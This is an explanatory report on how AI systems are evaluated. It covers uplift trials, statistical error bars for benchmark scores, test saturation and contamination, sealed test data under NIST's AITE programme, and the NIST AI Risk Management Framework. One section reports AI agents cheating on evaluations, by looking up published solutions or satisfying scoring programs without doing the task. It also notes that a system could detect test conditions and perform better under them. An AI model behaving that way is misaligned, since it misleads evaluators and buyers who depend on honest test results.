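But customised tests are harder to compare. If the forty hospitals in the earlier example each define a transcription error differently, each learns about its own wards but cannot use the others' results, and much of the $2 million of duplicated testing remains. The hospitals could save some of that money and still test locally by sharing definitions, recordings and scoring programs. NIST's comment period closed only on October 6, 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether organisations make better decisions with the framework.

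### Measuring the change in what people can do

A hospital may care more about whether its doctors make fewer mistakes with AI software than about the software's accuracy. NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, concerns this kind of effect and is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without the AI system. If people chose for themselves, the more skilled might also be more likely to use AI, and the difference in results between the groups would partly reflect their skill rather than the system's effect.

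Uplift can be much smaller than a benchmark suggests. If people working alone got 60% of decisions right and a system got 90%, the difference would be 30 percentage points. But participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues handed only about 58% of their decisions to a system they could identify as good. If people handed over that share of their decisions, chosen at random, they would get about 77% right, an uplift of 17 points.

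Much of the interest in uplift comes from biosecurity. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that included cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed the core tasks. Even with catastrophic risk set aside, a company could use the same design to find out whether AI helps it train laboratory technicians.

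The trial also shows how quickly results date, since its participants used models from mid-2025 and much stronger ones were on sale by the end of 2026. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such studies. The remedies the paper describes include standard libraries of tasks and evaluation software with recorded versions. Both would make it cheaper to repeat a study with a new model, and many researchers could share them.

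### Do uplift methods suit productivity?

Keller and colleagues' open questions include how to define and measure AI-driven productivity. An uplift study can measure hours saved or work completed. METR's studies of software developers show what makes such measurement difficult.

An early METR trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judged its data unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. For example, if AI would cut working time by 50% for 30 out of 100 developers and by 5% for the other 70, the true average saving would be 18.5%, but a study that the first 30 declined to join would find 5%. Some participants also ran several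 AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

A study that compares two AI systems doesn't need a group without AI. In the pilot study of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants received either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 at random and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design suits the 1,000 companies because they were choosing between two systems. A company could not use it to decide whether to buy AI at all, and results from one programming task are weak evidence about accounting or nursing.

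The result of an evaluation also depends on which outcome it measures. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI tools had made them 3 times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because extra output, such as three times as many charts, may not be needed. These self-reported estimates may be far off, but a trial that measured only speed could also overstate the economic benefit.

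Uplift methods therefore work best for measuring productivity when the task is fixed and the outcome is close to something an employer would pay for. Researchers in other fields have long experience with randomized trials, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts 33 guidelines from fields including economics, psychology and health.

### Social science or metrology?

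Some see AI evaluation as a social science. On this view, a capability is like intelligence or extraversion in that evaluators cannot observe it directly and must infer it from patterns across many imperfect tests. Others hope AI evaluation can become metrology, with agreed quantities, references and uncertainties. *The Singapore Consensus* calls for better metrology to make risk measurements "precise and repeatable". Perrier points out that colour once seemed purely subjective, until scientists explained it through the spectrum of light.

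The social-science view better describes claims about reasoning or general intelligence. Repeating a test precisely does not establish what it measures, and no discovery comparable to the spectrum has yet provided a unit for measuring reasoning.

Metrology includes quantities that depend on an agreed procedure. To test the hardness of steel, an engineer presses a specified tip into the metal with a specified force and measures the dent. A different tip or force gives a different number. Buyers and sellers can still rely on the result because they follow the same procedure and check their machines against reference blocks of known hardness. AI evaluation could work like this for narrow quantities, such as the share of drug names that a transcription system gets wrong on specified recordings.

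This favours spending public money on shared procedures, reference models and carefully checked answer keys before funding a search for a unit of intelligence. The comparison with steel hardness testing is limited because, unlike a steel bar, a model can learn the test questions beforehand if its developer trains it on them.

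## How to put error bars on a benchmark score

Even with an agreed procedure, a carefully checked answer key and a model that has never seen the questions, a score depends partly on luck. A system that gets 80% of 500 questions right might have got 78% or 81% on another 500 of the same kind. Pollsters face the same problem when they question a thousand voters to learn about millions, and AI evaluators can use the same arithmetic.

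### How far luck can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of similar questions. Sampling error is the gap between a system's score on the draw and its score on the whole collection, and the standard error is the typical size of that gap. For a score p on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

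√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If evaluators built intervals like this for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.

The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. That is a problem for tests whose questions are expensive to write. On a test with 50 questions, the interval around a score of 80% is ±11 points.

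The formula also fails for extreme scores on short tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems in TheoPhysEval, and the formula gives an interval from 94% to an impossible 102%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes an author checklist with a warning about such out-of-range error bars. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 90% to just under 100%.

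### Is 83% better than 80%?

Suppose a second system scores 83%. If the two systems answered different sets of 500 questions, their standard errors combine like those of the shop scale and the test weight, so the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. Dividing the 3-point difference by 2.5 gives a z-score of 1.2. This is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which two equally good systems would reach only about 5% of the time, so the second system's lead could easily be luck.

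If both systems answered the same 500 questions, an evaluator can compare them question by question:

| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First system right | 380 | 20 |
| First system wrong | 35 | 65 |

The systems differ on only 55 questions. The standard error of the difference is now √((55/500 − 0.03²)/500), or about 1.5 points, and z rises to 2.0. An unusually hard set of questions would have lowered both scores, so the difference between them has less sampling error. The result is still borderline, since an exact calculation shows that two equally good systems would have a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

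To reach the same precision with separate questions, testers would need about 1,380 for each system, or 2,760 in total instead of 500. Suppose the second system is better by 3 points and a buyer picks whichever scores higher. The buyer will choose correctly about 89% of the time if the systems answered different questions, and about 98% if they answered the same ones. For the 1,000 companies in the earlier example, each with $200,000 at stake, those 9 percentage points are worth $18 million in expectation, although the companies will all be right or all be wrong because they rely on the same test.

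Buyers also need more than the totals. If two systems score 80% and 83% on the same 500 questions, they could disagree on as few as 15 questions or as many as 185, and z could be anywhere from 3.9 to 1.1. A tester can settle this by publishing which questions each system got right, even without the text of the questions. Miller suggests that reports give at least the difference between the systems, its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

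Miller gives an example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins on a maths benchmark by 2.5 points, while Dreadnought wins by about 3 points on both a programming benchmark and a multilingual maths benchmark. After a proper paired analysis, only Galleon's win can be distinguished from noise, because the programming benchmark has only 164 questions and the multilingual one consists of the same problems in several languages. A buyer who counted wins would choose Dreadnought, even though the two benchmarks it won are too imprecise to show whether the models differ on them.

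Evaluators can work out beforehand how many questions they need. If the true gap is 3 points, the 500-question test above would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 950 questions. Miller gets 969 with slightly different assumptions and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that each question is a separate draw. If a test of a diagnostic tool has 500 questions about 100 patients, five for each, a tool that misreads one patient's scan may get all five wrong. In the extreme case where each patient's five answers are always all right or all wrong, the test effectively has only 100 independent questions, and the interval around a score of 80% widens from ±3.5 points to ±7.8.

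Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models on three published benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On the multilingual maths test, which has 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On another reading test it rose by only 10%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction for each benchmark, and to do that they need to know which questions are related.

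### Repeated runs and two kinds of accuracy

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Its score therefore depends on chance in its answers as well as in the selection of questions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions that the test could have included. If a system always gives the same answers and gets 400 of 500 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, while its generalized accuracy is estimated at 80%, give or take 3.5 points. A buyer usually needs generalized accuracy, because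 the buyer's questions will not be on the test.

Repeated runs make both estimates more precise, but by different amounts. Miller's illustration assumes that a model's chance of success varies evenly across questions, from 0 to 100%. For a 500-question test, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
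| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 |

Adding questions is the only way to bring the second column below 1.3. An evaluator who runs 500 questions ten times and treats the results as 5,000 independent answers will get 0.7 points, half the correct figure for generalized accuracy.

Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls it. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Without the randomness, a model would always get a true-or-false question right if it had been right 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it had been right 40% of the time. In the example above, the standard error of generalized accuracy would stay at 2.2 points.

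For AI 800-3, NIST staff applied these ideas to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but repeated runs allowed narrower ones. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a developer could correctly report that its model beat another on the test even though a buyer should not expect the same advantage elsewhere.

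The NIST team got the narrowest intervals from generalized linear mixed models, a method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the method gives each AI system an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that the probability p of a correct answer satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d.

A system with an ability of 2 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 88% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 right half the time. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It relies on more assumptions than simple averaging, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

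The estimates also show where the errors come from. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question, and more between different questions, than their results on the logic problems. A company could catch some of the logic errors by asking the same question twice and looking for disagreement, but this would work less well for the table problems, where a model is more likely to repeat its mistake.

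On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with the questions' difficulty for models. A test-writer who wants a mix of easy and hard questions therefore can't rely on human judgement alone.

NIST published AI 800-3 in February 2026 as a finished report. It describes statistical methods that evaluators are free to adopt.

### Test conditions that the interval leaves out

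A score also depends on choices the evaluator makes before the test begins, which neither source of luck covers. Suppose a model gets five attempts at each question and has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each attempt. An evaluator who averages the attempts will report 60%. One who requires at least three correct answers out of five will report 68%, and one who accepts a single correct answer will report 99%. With 5,000 questions, each score would have a narrow interval that excluded the other two.

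The wording of the instructions, the tools available to the model and the computing budget can matter as much. Many models have an adjustable "reasoning effort", and a higher setting usually improves the score but costs more. A buyer who pays for the cheap setting should not expect the score the developer got with the expensive one. The company that hosts the model also matters, because providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one runs a compressed version (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, 2026).

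NIST covers these choices in AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a voluntary guide whose expected readers include business decision-makers and procurement specialists. The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the agency recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and making only claims that the test supports. It also treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model may look up the answers.

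Researchers at Princeton University quote more of the draft in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). NIST based the draft's advice on uncertainty partly on Technical Note 1900, its general guide to measurement uncertainty, so the draft applies metrology to AI quite directly. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, because a buyer needs the individual results to make a paired comparison. NIST also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for variation due to prompt format.

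The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft presents the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that AI agents often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

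Their proposal would make testing more expensive, since five runs cost about five times as much as one. The expense seems worthwhile for software that will act without supervision, because failures that always occur on the same tasks are easier for a business to plan around than unpredictable ones. For a rough comparison of two chatbots, the money might be better spent on more questions.

NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. The international network's guide still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. A final version may have a different number, because NIST put its November draft on uplift in another series.

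### Precise answers to the wrong question

Suppose the transcription system from the earlier example gets 97% of drug names right on 5,000 quiet-office recordings, with an interval of ±0.5 points. Another 45,000 such recordings would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the system performs on a crowded hospital ward.

A hospital would learn more from 100 recordings made on its own wards, even if the result were 85% with an interval of ±7 points, than from a more precise score on recordings unlike its own. Construct validity therefore comes first, because better statistics do little for a test that measures the wrong thing. Errors in the answer key and leaked questions can also shift a score by more than the width of its interval.

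### How often evaluators report uncertainty

The best available count is still the 16% that Bean and colleagues found among articles on new benchmarks, but that figure may not apply to the scores developers publish when they release a model. Miller wrote in late 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer evaluations, and named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception. But Miller judged some of that report's intervals too narrow, because they were calculated without accounting for grouped questions, and others too wide.

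Written expectations have since become clearer. The 2026 author checklist mentioned earlier calls for researchers to include error bars or significance tests for their main claims and to state which sources of variation the bars cover. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the private evaluator Artificial Analysis, includes the firm's test settings and prompt templates. Neither example shows how common these practices are among evaluators.

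Most missing error bars are more likely due to incentives than to effort, because anyone who has the results can calculate a standard error with one line of code. A developer whose lead is smaller than the noise has no commercial reason to point this out, and one that publishes wide intervals looks worse than a rival that publishes none. A reporting rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

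## Why AI tests wear out and how sealed test data help

An AI benchmark can stop being useful within months, while a carefully handled steel test weight can check shop scales for decades. Benchmarks wear out because AI systems improve until nearly all of them pass, and because developers get to know the questions. Testers therefore have to keep paying for new questions and decide how much to reveal about them.

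### Saturation, contamination and tuning

A benchmark is saturated when the systems people want to compare get nearly everything right. SvelteBench, a test of programming with the web framework Svelte, lists 286 models, and 39 of them score 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scores 98.9%, slightly below Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the list is almost no help in choosing between the two.

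The same list still separates weaker models, so it can help someone choose a small one to run on their own computer. Some buyers only need to know whether a system is good enough, and a test that most systems pass can still show that.

But scores near 100% can hide differences that matter. A transcription system that gets 99.9% of drug names right makes a tenth as many errors as one that gets 99% right. On a test with 100 names, the worse system would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

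Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on internet text and people post benchmark questions online. Suppose two systems would each score 80% on a 500-question test if neither had seen the questions. If one has memorised the answers to 100 of them, it will score 84%. Error bars don't account for this inflation, and contamination is harder to notice than saturation because the higher score looks like progress.

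A developer can also tune a model to a test without using any of its questions, for example by training it on thousands of problems in the same format. Some of what the model learns may be useful elsewhere. If it mostly learns the format, its score will rise more than its usefulness to a buyer.

### How much one question can tell a tester

Esposito and Zhang combine these effects in a formula for an item's discriminating power, d, which is how well the item separates the leading systems:

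d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading systems, and z measures the item's exposure through contamination or tuning, from 0 if developers know nothing about it to 1 if it is fully exposed. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability and falls off on both sides, because testers learn little from an item that every system gets right or every system gets wrong.

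Esposito and Zhang do not specify the exact shape of φ. A standard choice, φ = 4p(1 − p), follows from the model in the last section, in which the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. This φ is 1 when p is 50% and nearly 0 when p is close to 0 or 100%. The table uses it for an item of difficulty 2. In the column for a published item, exposure rises from 0 to 0.5 and then 0.8.

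| Leading capability (c) | Chance of a correct answer | Power if secret | Power if published | Power of a secret item of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

In the last row, 500 secret items give a tester about as much information as 35 fresh items of the right difficulty, and 500 published items give about as much as 7. Secrecy slows this loss of information but doesn't stop it, so even a tester whose items never leak still has to write harder ones.

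The factor (1 − z) understates the harm when exposure is uneven. If only one developer has trained on an item, the item still separates the systems, but by their exposure to the answer. Esposito and Zhang account for this in their model with a separate term for systematic bias.

### Publish the procedure and keep the questions secret

Esposito and Zhang also model how a benchmark's validity changes over time. Each year the benchmark loses a fraction δ of its validity and gains an amount A from new items, so its validity settles at A/δ, where the loss equals the gain. If published items lose 50% of their validity a year, secret items lose 20%, and the tester adds 20 units of validity a year, the published benchmark settles at 40 units and the secret one at 100, for the same spending on new items.

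In this model, publishing the items raises δ because developers can train on them. Publishing the procedure lowers δ. When a tester discloses who writes the items, how it checks for contamination, how it calculates scores and when it retires old items, outsiders can hold it to account, which improves the new items. The model assumes the direction of both effects, and their size is unknown. The first assumption is plausible, given that models did worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's.

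When a tester publishes items, outsiders can find mistakes in the answer key, such as the ones in TheoPhysEval. The model leaves out this benefit. A tester can recover part of it by publishing items after retiring them and by letting outside experts check the live ones in confidence.

The US government has also kept a testing procedure secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but did not release it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. There may be security reasons to hide particular tests, but without even a general account of the method, a company that buys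 a tested model cannot tell what the test covered.

### Does scarce expertise make new questions expensive?

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing worn-out test items gets steadily more expensive because few experts can write questions that are hard for the best systems. Their model assumes this rising cost, and their evidence for it is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who do AI training and evaluation work through micro1. On average, these people earn about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the quarter with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earn 35 to 50% more.

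micro1 recruits and supplies such experts, so it gains if customers believe they are scarce. Even taken at face value, the figures show a modest effect. Paying a specialist 50% extra raises the labour cost of a question by half, which is small beside the rate at which AI improves. The data also compare easy and hard tasks with each other, so they can't show whether the cost of testing the best systems is rising over time.

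Rising costs are more likely due to the number of hours people spend on the tasks. To estimate time horizons, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly rate, 8-hour tasks would cost a quarter as much.

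In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found for METR that by November 2026 the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, tasks have to become ten times as long each year to stay equally hard, so a year later the $1 million exercise would cost about $10 million, even with no rise in pay.

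Longer tasks are not always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Another problem is that few people may finish the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's estimates by 28 to 47%.

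Testers can avoid much of this expense if they don't need to express results in human hours. A buyer comparing two systems on a 32-hour task needs a reliable way to mark their work, but doesn't need a person to do the task.

AI can also write and check many hard questions. For example, it can plant a subtle fault in a large program and ask another system to find it. The answer is known from the start, and a computer can confirm it by running the repaired program, so no expert needs to be able to find the fault. AI has also found mistakes in experts' answers, as it did in TheoPhysEval. These methods work best where an answer is easy to verify. Testers still have to check that planted faults resemble real ones, and they should avoid using one developer's model to write questions for its competitors' models.

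AI models do not yet seem good at deciding what is worth testing. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may narrow.

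Esposito and Zhang are therefore probably right that keeping tests current will be a continuing expense, but scarce expertise explains only part of that expense. For a public laboratory with a fixed budget, the cheapest questions to renew are those with answers that a computer can check or that existing records contain. Using such questions lets the experts concentrate on choosing what to test.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

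NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two groups of participants in the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data.

A hospital with thousands of scans and later biopsy results could contribute a test of diagnostic tools without publishing patient records. The hospital would get an evaluation it might not have the staff to run, and other hospitals could see the scores.

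To keep test data sealed, developers have to submit their models to the tester. If a developer ran the model on its own servers, every test image would pass through them, and secrecy would depend on the developer's promise not to keep copies. AITE puts models into a sequestered test environment, and NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material. In an earlier NIST programme for analysing video, developers also submitted runnable software, which NIST tested on sealed data with its own hardware, according to the *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019).

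This arrangement may deter the companies whose models buyers most want to compare, because participation is voluntary and a leading developer's model is its most valuable secret.

AITE began with three tasks, all involving images. Lower scores are better in each. The last column shows the score a system could get without looking at the images, calculated from the scoring formulas.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Trials | First model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
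|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | How likely it is that a plot shows no dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 at most |
| Human genome | Whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of sequencing data | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

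The scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results* come from a single unnamed example model, which NIST used to launch the programme. On quantum dots, the model did worse than a system that assigned every possibility a one-third chance. On the genome task, it did worse than a coin toss, and reversing all its answers would have cut its error rate to 0.44. It may have detected a real pattern in the images but misinterpreted the question.

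NIST keeps the images secret but publishes how it made and scored each test, so outsiders can check some of the work. A physics-based algorithm assigned the labels for the quantum-dot test, and four experts independently confirmed them, according to NIST's specification (2026). According to its own NIST specification (2026), the genome test concentrates on difficult regions, so its error rates would overstate those across a whole genome.

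The public safety test shows that readers can question a published scoring formula without seeing any test images. In its specification, NIST (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency and assumes that non-emergencies are 99 times as common as emergencies. The score is then the share of emergencies missed plus 1,980 times the share of false alarms. With 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score, but the example model's total is only 0.07. Either that model raised no false alarms, or NIST used different weights from those it published. The weights may be reversed, since a missed emergency is usually worse than a wasted minute for a dispatcher. The videos are also scripted, so scores may not show how well a system would handle real emergencies.

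NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, at a pace that depends on capacity and interest. It aims for hundreds of tests and a public leaderboard that names each model and states the uncertainty of its scores (NIST, 2026). NIST intends to post results for every system submitted, which would stop developers from entering many versions and revealing only the best. For now, the agency warns against assuming that a model will do as well on other data. AITE currently has three tests and one example model, which are enough to try out the procedure but too few to help many buyers.

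### What face recognition testing suggests

NIST has tested face recognition software in much the same way for more than two decades. One of its smaller programmes involved images of child sexual exploitation, which NIST could not have given to developers. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes a plan in which developers would send their algorithms to NIST over three phases. NIST would give them interim results after the first two phases and publish a report after the third. Developers could take part anonymously, which makes entry less risky for them but the results less useful to buyers.

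The main programme attracted much of the industry. In 2018 NIST reported on 127 algorithms from 39 developers. The best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with about 4% in 2014. NIST attributed the improvement to deep neural networks, which developers would probably have adopted even without the tests. The tests let buyers see how much the algorithms had improved and which suppliers had achieved it. Vendors advertise their results, and government agencies consider them when buying.

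In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found a problem that average scores had hidden. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The gap varied widely between algorithms, so buyers could use the results to avoid the worst ones.

One criticism is that much of the test data came from police mugshots and visa photographs, which are clearer than images from a shop's security camera. The algorithm a developer sends to NIST may also differ from the product it sells. And the tests measure only the software, while a wrongful arrest also depends on what a police officer does with a match.

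Unlike many AI tests, NIST's face recognition tests could use millions of images without paying experts to write an answer key, because government records already show whose face is in each photograph. A very large test can still separate systems that are right 99.8% and 99.9% of the time, which delays saturation. AI testers could find similar material in settled insurance claims or in scans whose diagnosis a biopsy later confirmed. Such material would be much harder to find for legal advice, where the right answer is often disputed.

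### Cheating by developers and cheating by models

AI agents themselves sometimes cheat on tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). CAISI has also found cheating in its evaluations of AI agents. For example, an agent may look up a published solution or satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

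If alignment is easy, deception by models should be much less of a problem for testers. A developer that wants its model to attempt a task honestly could train it to do so, and testers could spend less on reading records of what agents did. An economic case that assumes easy alignment should therefore give little weight to the benefit of catching deceptive models.

Some apparent cheating would remain because the tester's instructions were unclear. If a programming test allows internet access and doesn't forbid looking up the solution, an agent that looks it up may be behaving as its developer intended, and an employer might even prefer that. The tester has to state the rules, and block access to the answers if looking them up would defeat the test's purpose.

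A company whose sales depend on a test score would still gain from training on leaked questions or tuning its model to a familiar format, and an obedient model would not make this harder. Sealed data remove the easiest of these methods, but a developer could still build a system that detects test conditions and performs better under them. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately did this with its diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Someone testing an AI system could similarly buy access as an ordinary customer and mix test questions with routine work.

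## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework works and what it changes

A hospital with a trustworthy score for an AI system still has to decide whether to install it, who is responsible for its mistakes and when to switch it off. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law, is a guide to making such decisions. Any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can download the framework for free and choose how much of it to follow.

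### A process with no pass mark

The AI RMF sets no unit for measuring risk and no limit on how much is acceptable, whereas an inspector checking a shop scale has a number for how far off the scale may be. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it lets organisations decide how much risk to accept within the law.

The framework divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes something an organisation should do or have in place, such as an inventory of its AI systems. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and a small firm may choose a few. About half of the subcategories call for documentation, and none sets a numerical target.

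NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For a tool that helps emergency nurses decide which patients to see first, they raise questions like these:

| Characteristic | A question about the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does it recognise urgent patients at this hospital, week after week? |
| Safe | What happens to a patient whose urgency it underrates? |
| Secure and resilient | Can staff keep working if it fails or someone tampers with it? |
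| Accountable and transparent | Do nurses know which suggestions come from software, and who answers for them? |
| Explainable and interpretable | Can a nurse see which signs led to a suggestion? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Does the vendor keep patients' notes? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does it miss more urgent patients in some groups than in others? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest and warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, removing personal details from the notes protects privacy but may make the tool less accurate. The hospital has to settle such trade-offs itself.

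Nearly all of the framework still matters if catastrophic risk is set aside. NIST names catastrophic risk as a reason to halt a project, but it gives the same advice when severe harm of any kind is already happening.

### A triage tool from policy to daily use

Suppose the hospital sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, and 2,500 of them need immediate care. Its nurses fail to recognise 8% of those, or 200 people. A vendor offers a tool that reads the intake notes and vital signs and suggests how urgent each case is.

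Most users start with Govern, which covers the whole organisation. The hospital begins by reviewing the law, its existing safety rules and its tolerance for risk. It makes an executive responsible for decisions about AI, trains staff and plans for the failure of a vendor's service. This work produces a written policy, an inventory entry for the triage tool and a record of who is in charge of it.

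For Map, the hospital uses the vendor's documents and its nurses' knowledge of the department to write down what the tool is for, where it is likely to fail and what harm a failure would do. An urgent patient left in the waiting room may die, and a false alarm takes a bed from someone else. The nurses also point out that notes are shorter when a patient speaks through an interpreter. Map produces a description of the setting and a list of risks, with the likelihood and severity of each. This is enough for an initial decision on whether to continue. The hospital decides to continue on condition that nurses using the tool miss no more than 8% of urgent patients.

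Measure starts with the most serious risks on that list. NIST asks organizations to test systems in conditions like those of real use, state the uncertainty, note any risk that can't be measured, and involve people who didn't build the system. The hospital has nurses assess the records of 400 past urgent patients, mixed with ordinary cases, with the tool's suggestions on the screen. They miss 24 of the 400 urgent patients, or 6%. The 95% interval runs from 3.7% to 8.3%, so the tool probably helps, but the hospital can't rule out that it makes no difference. The nurses miss 6 of the 40 patients who needed an interpreter (15%) and 18 of the other 360 (5%). Forty patients are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the gap is a reason for caution.

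In Manage, the hospital uses these results to decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. NIST also asks the hospital to consider whether something other than AI would do the job, such as hiring another triage nurse. The hospital buys the tool but switches it off for patients who need an interpreter. It records the decision, the risk that remains, a monitoring plan, and the miss rate at which staff must stop using the tool.

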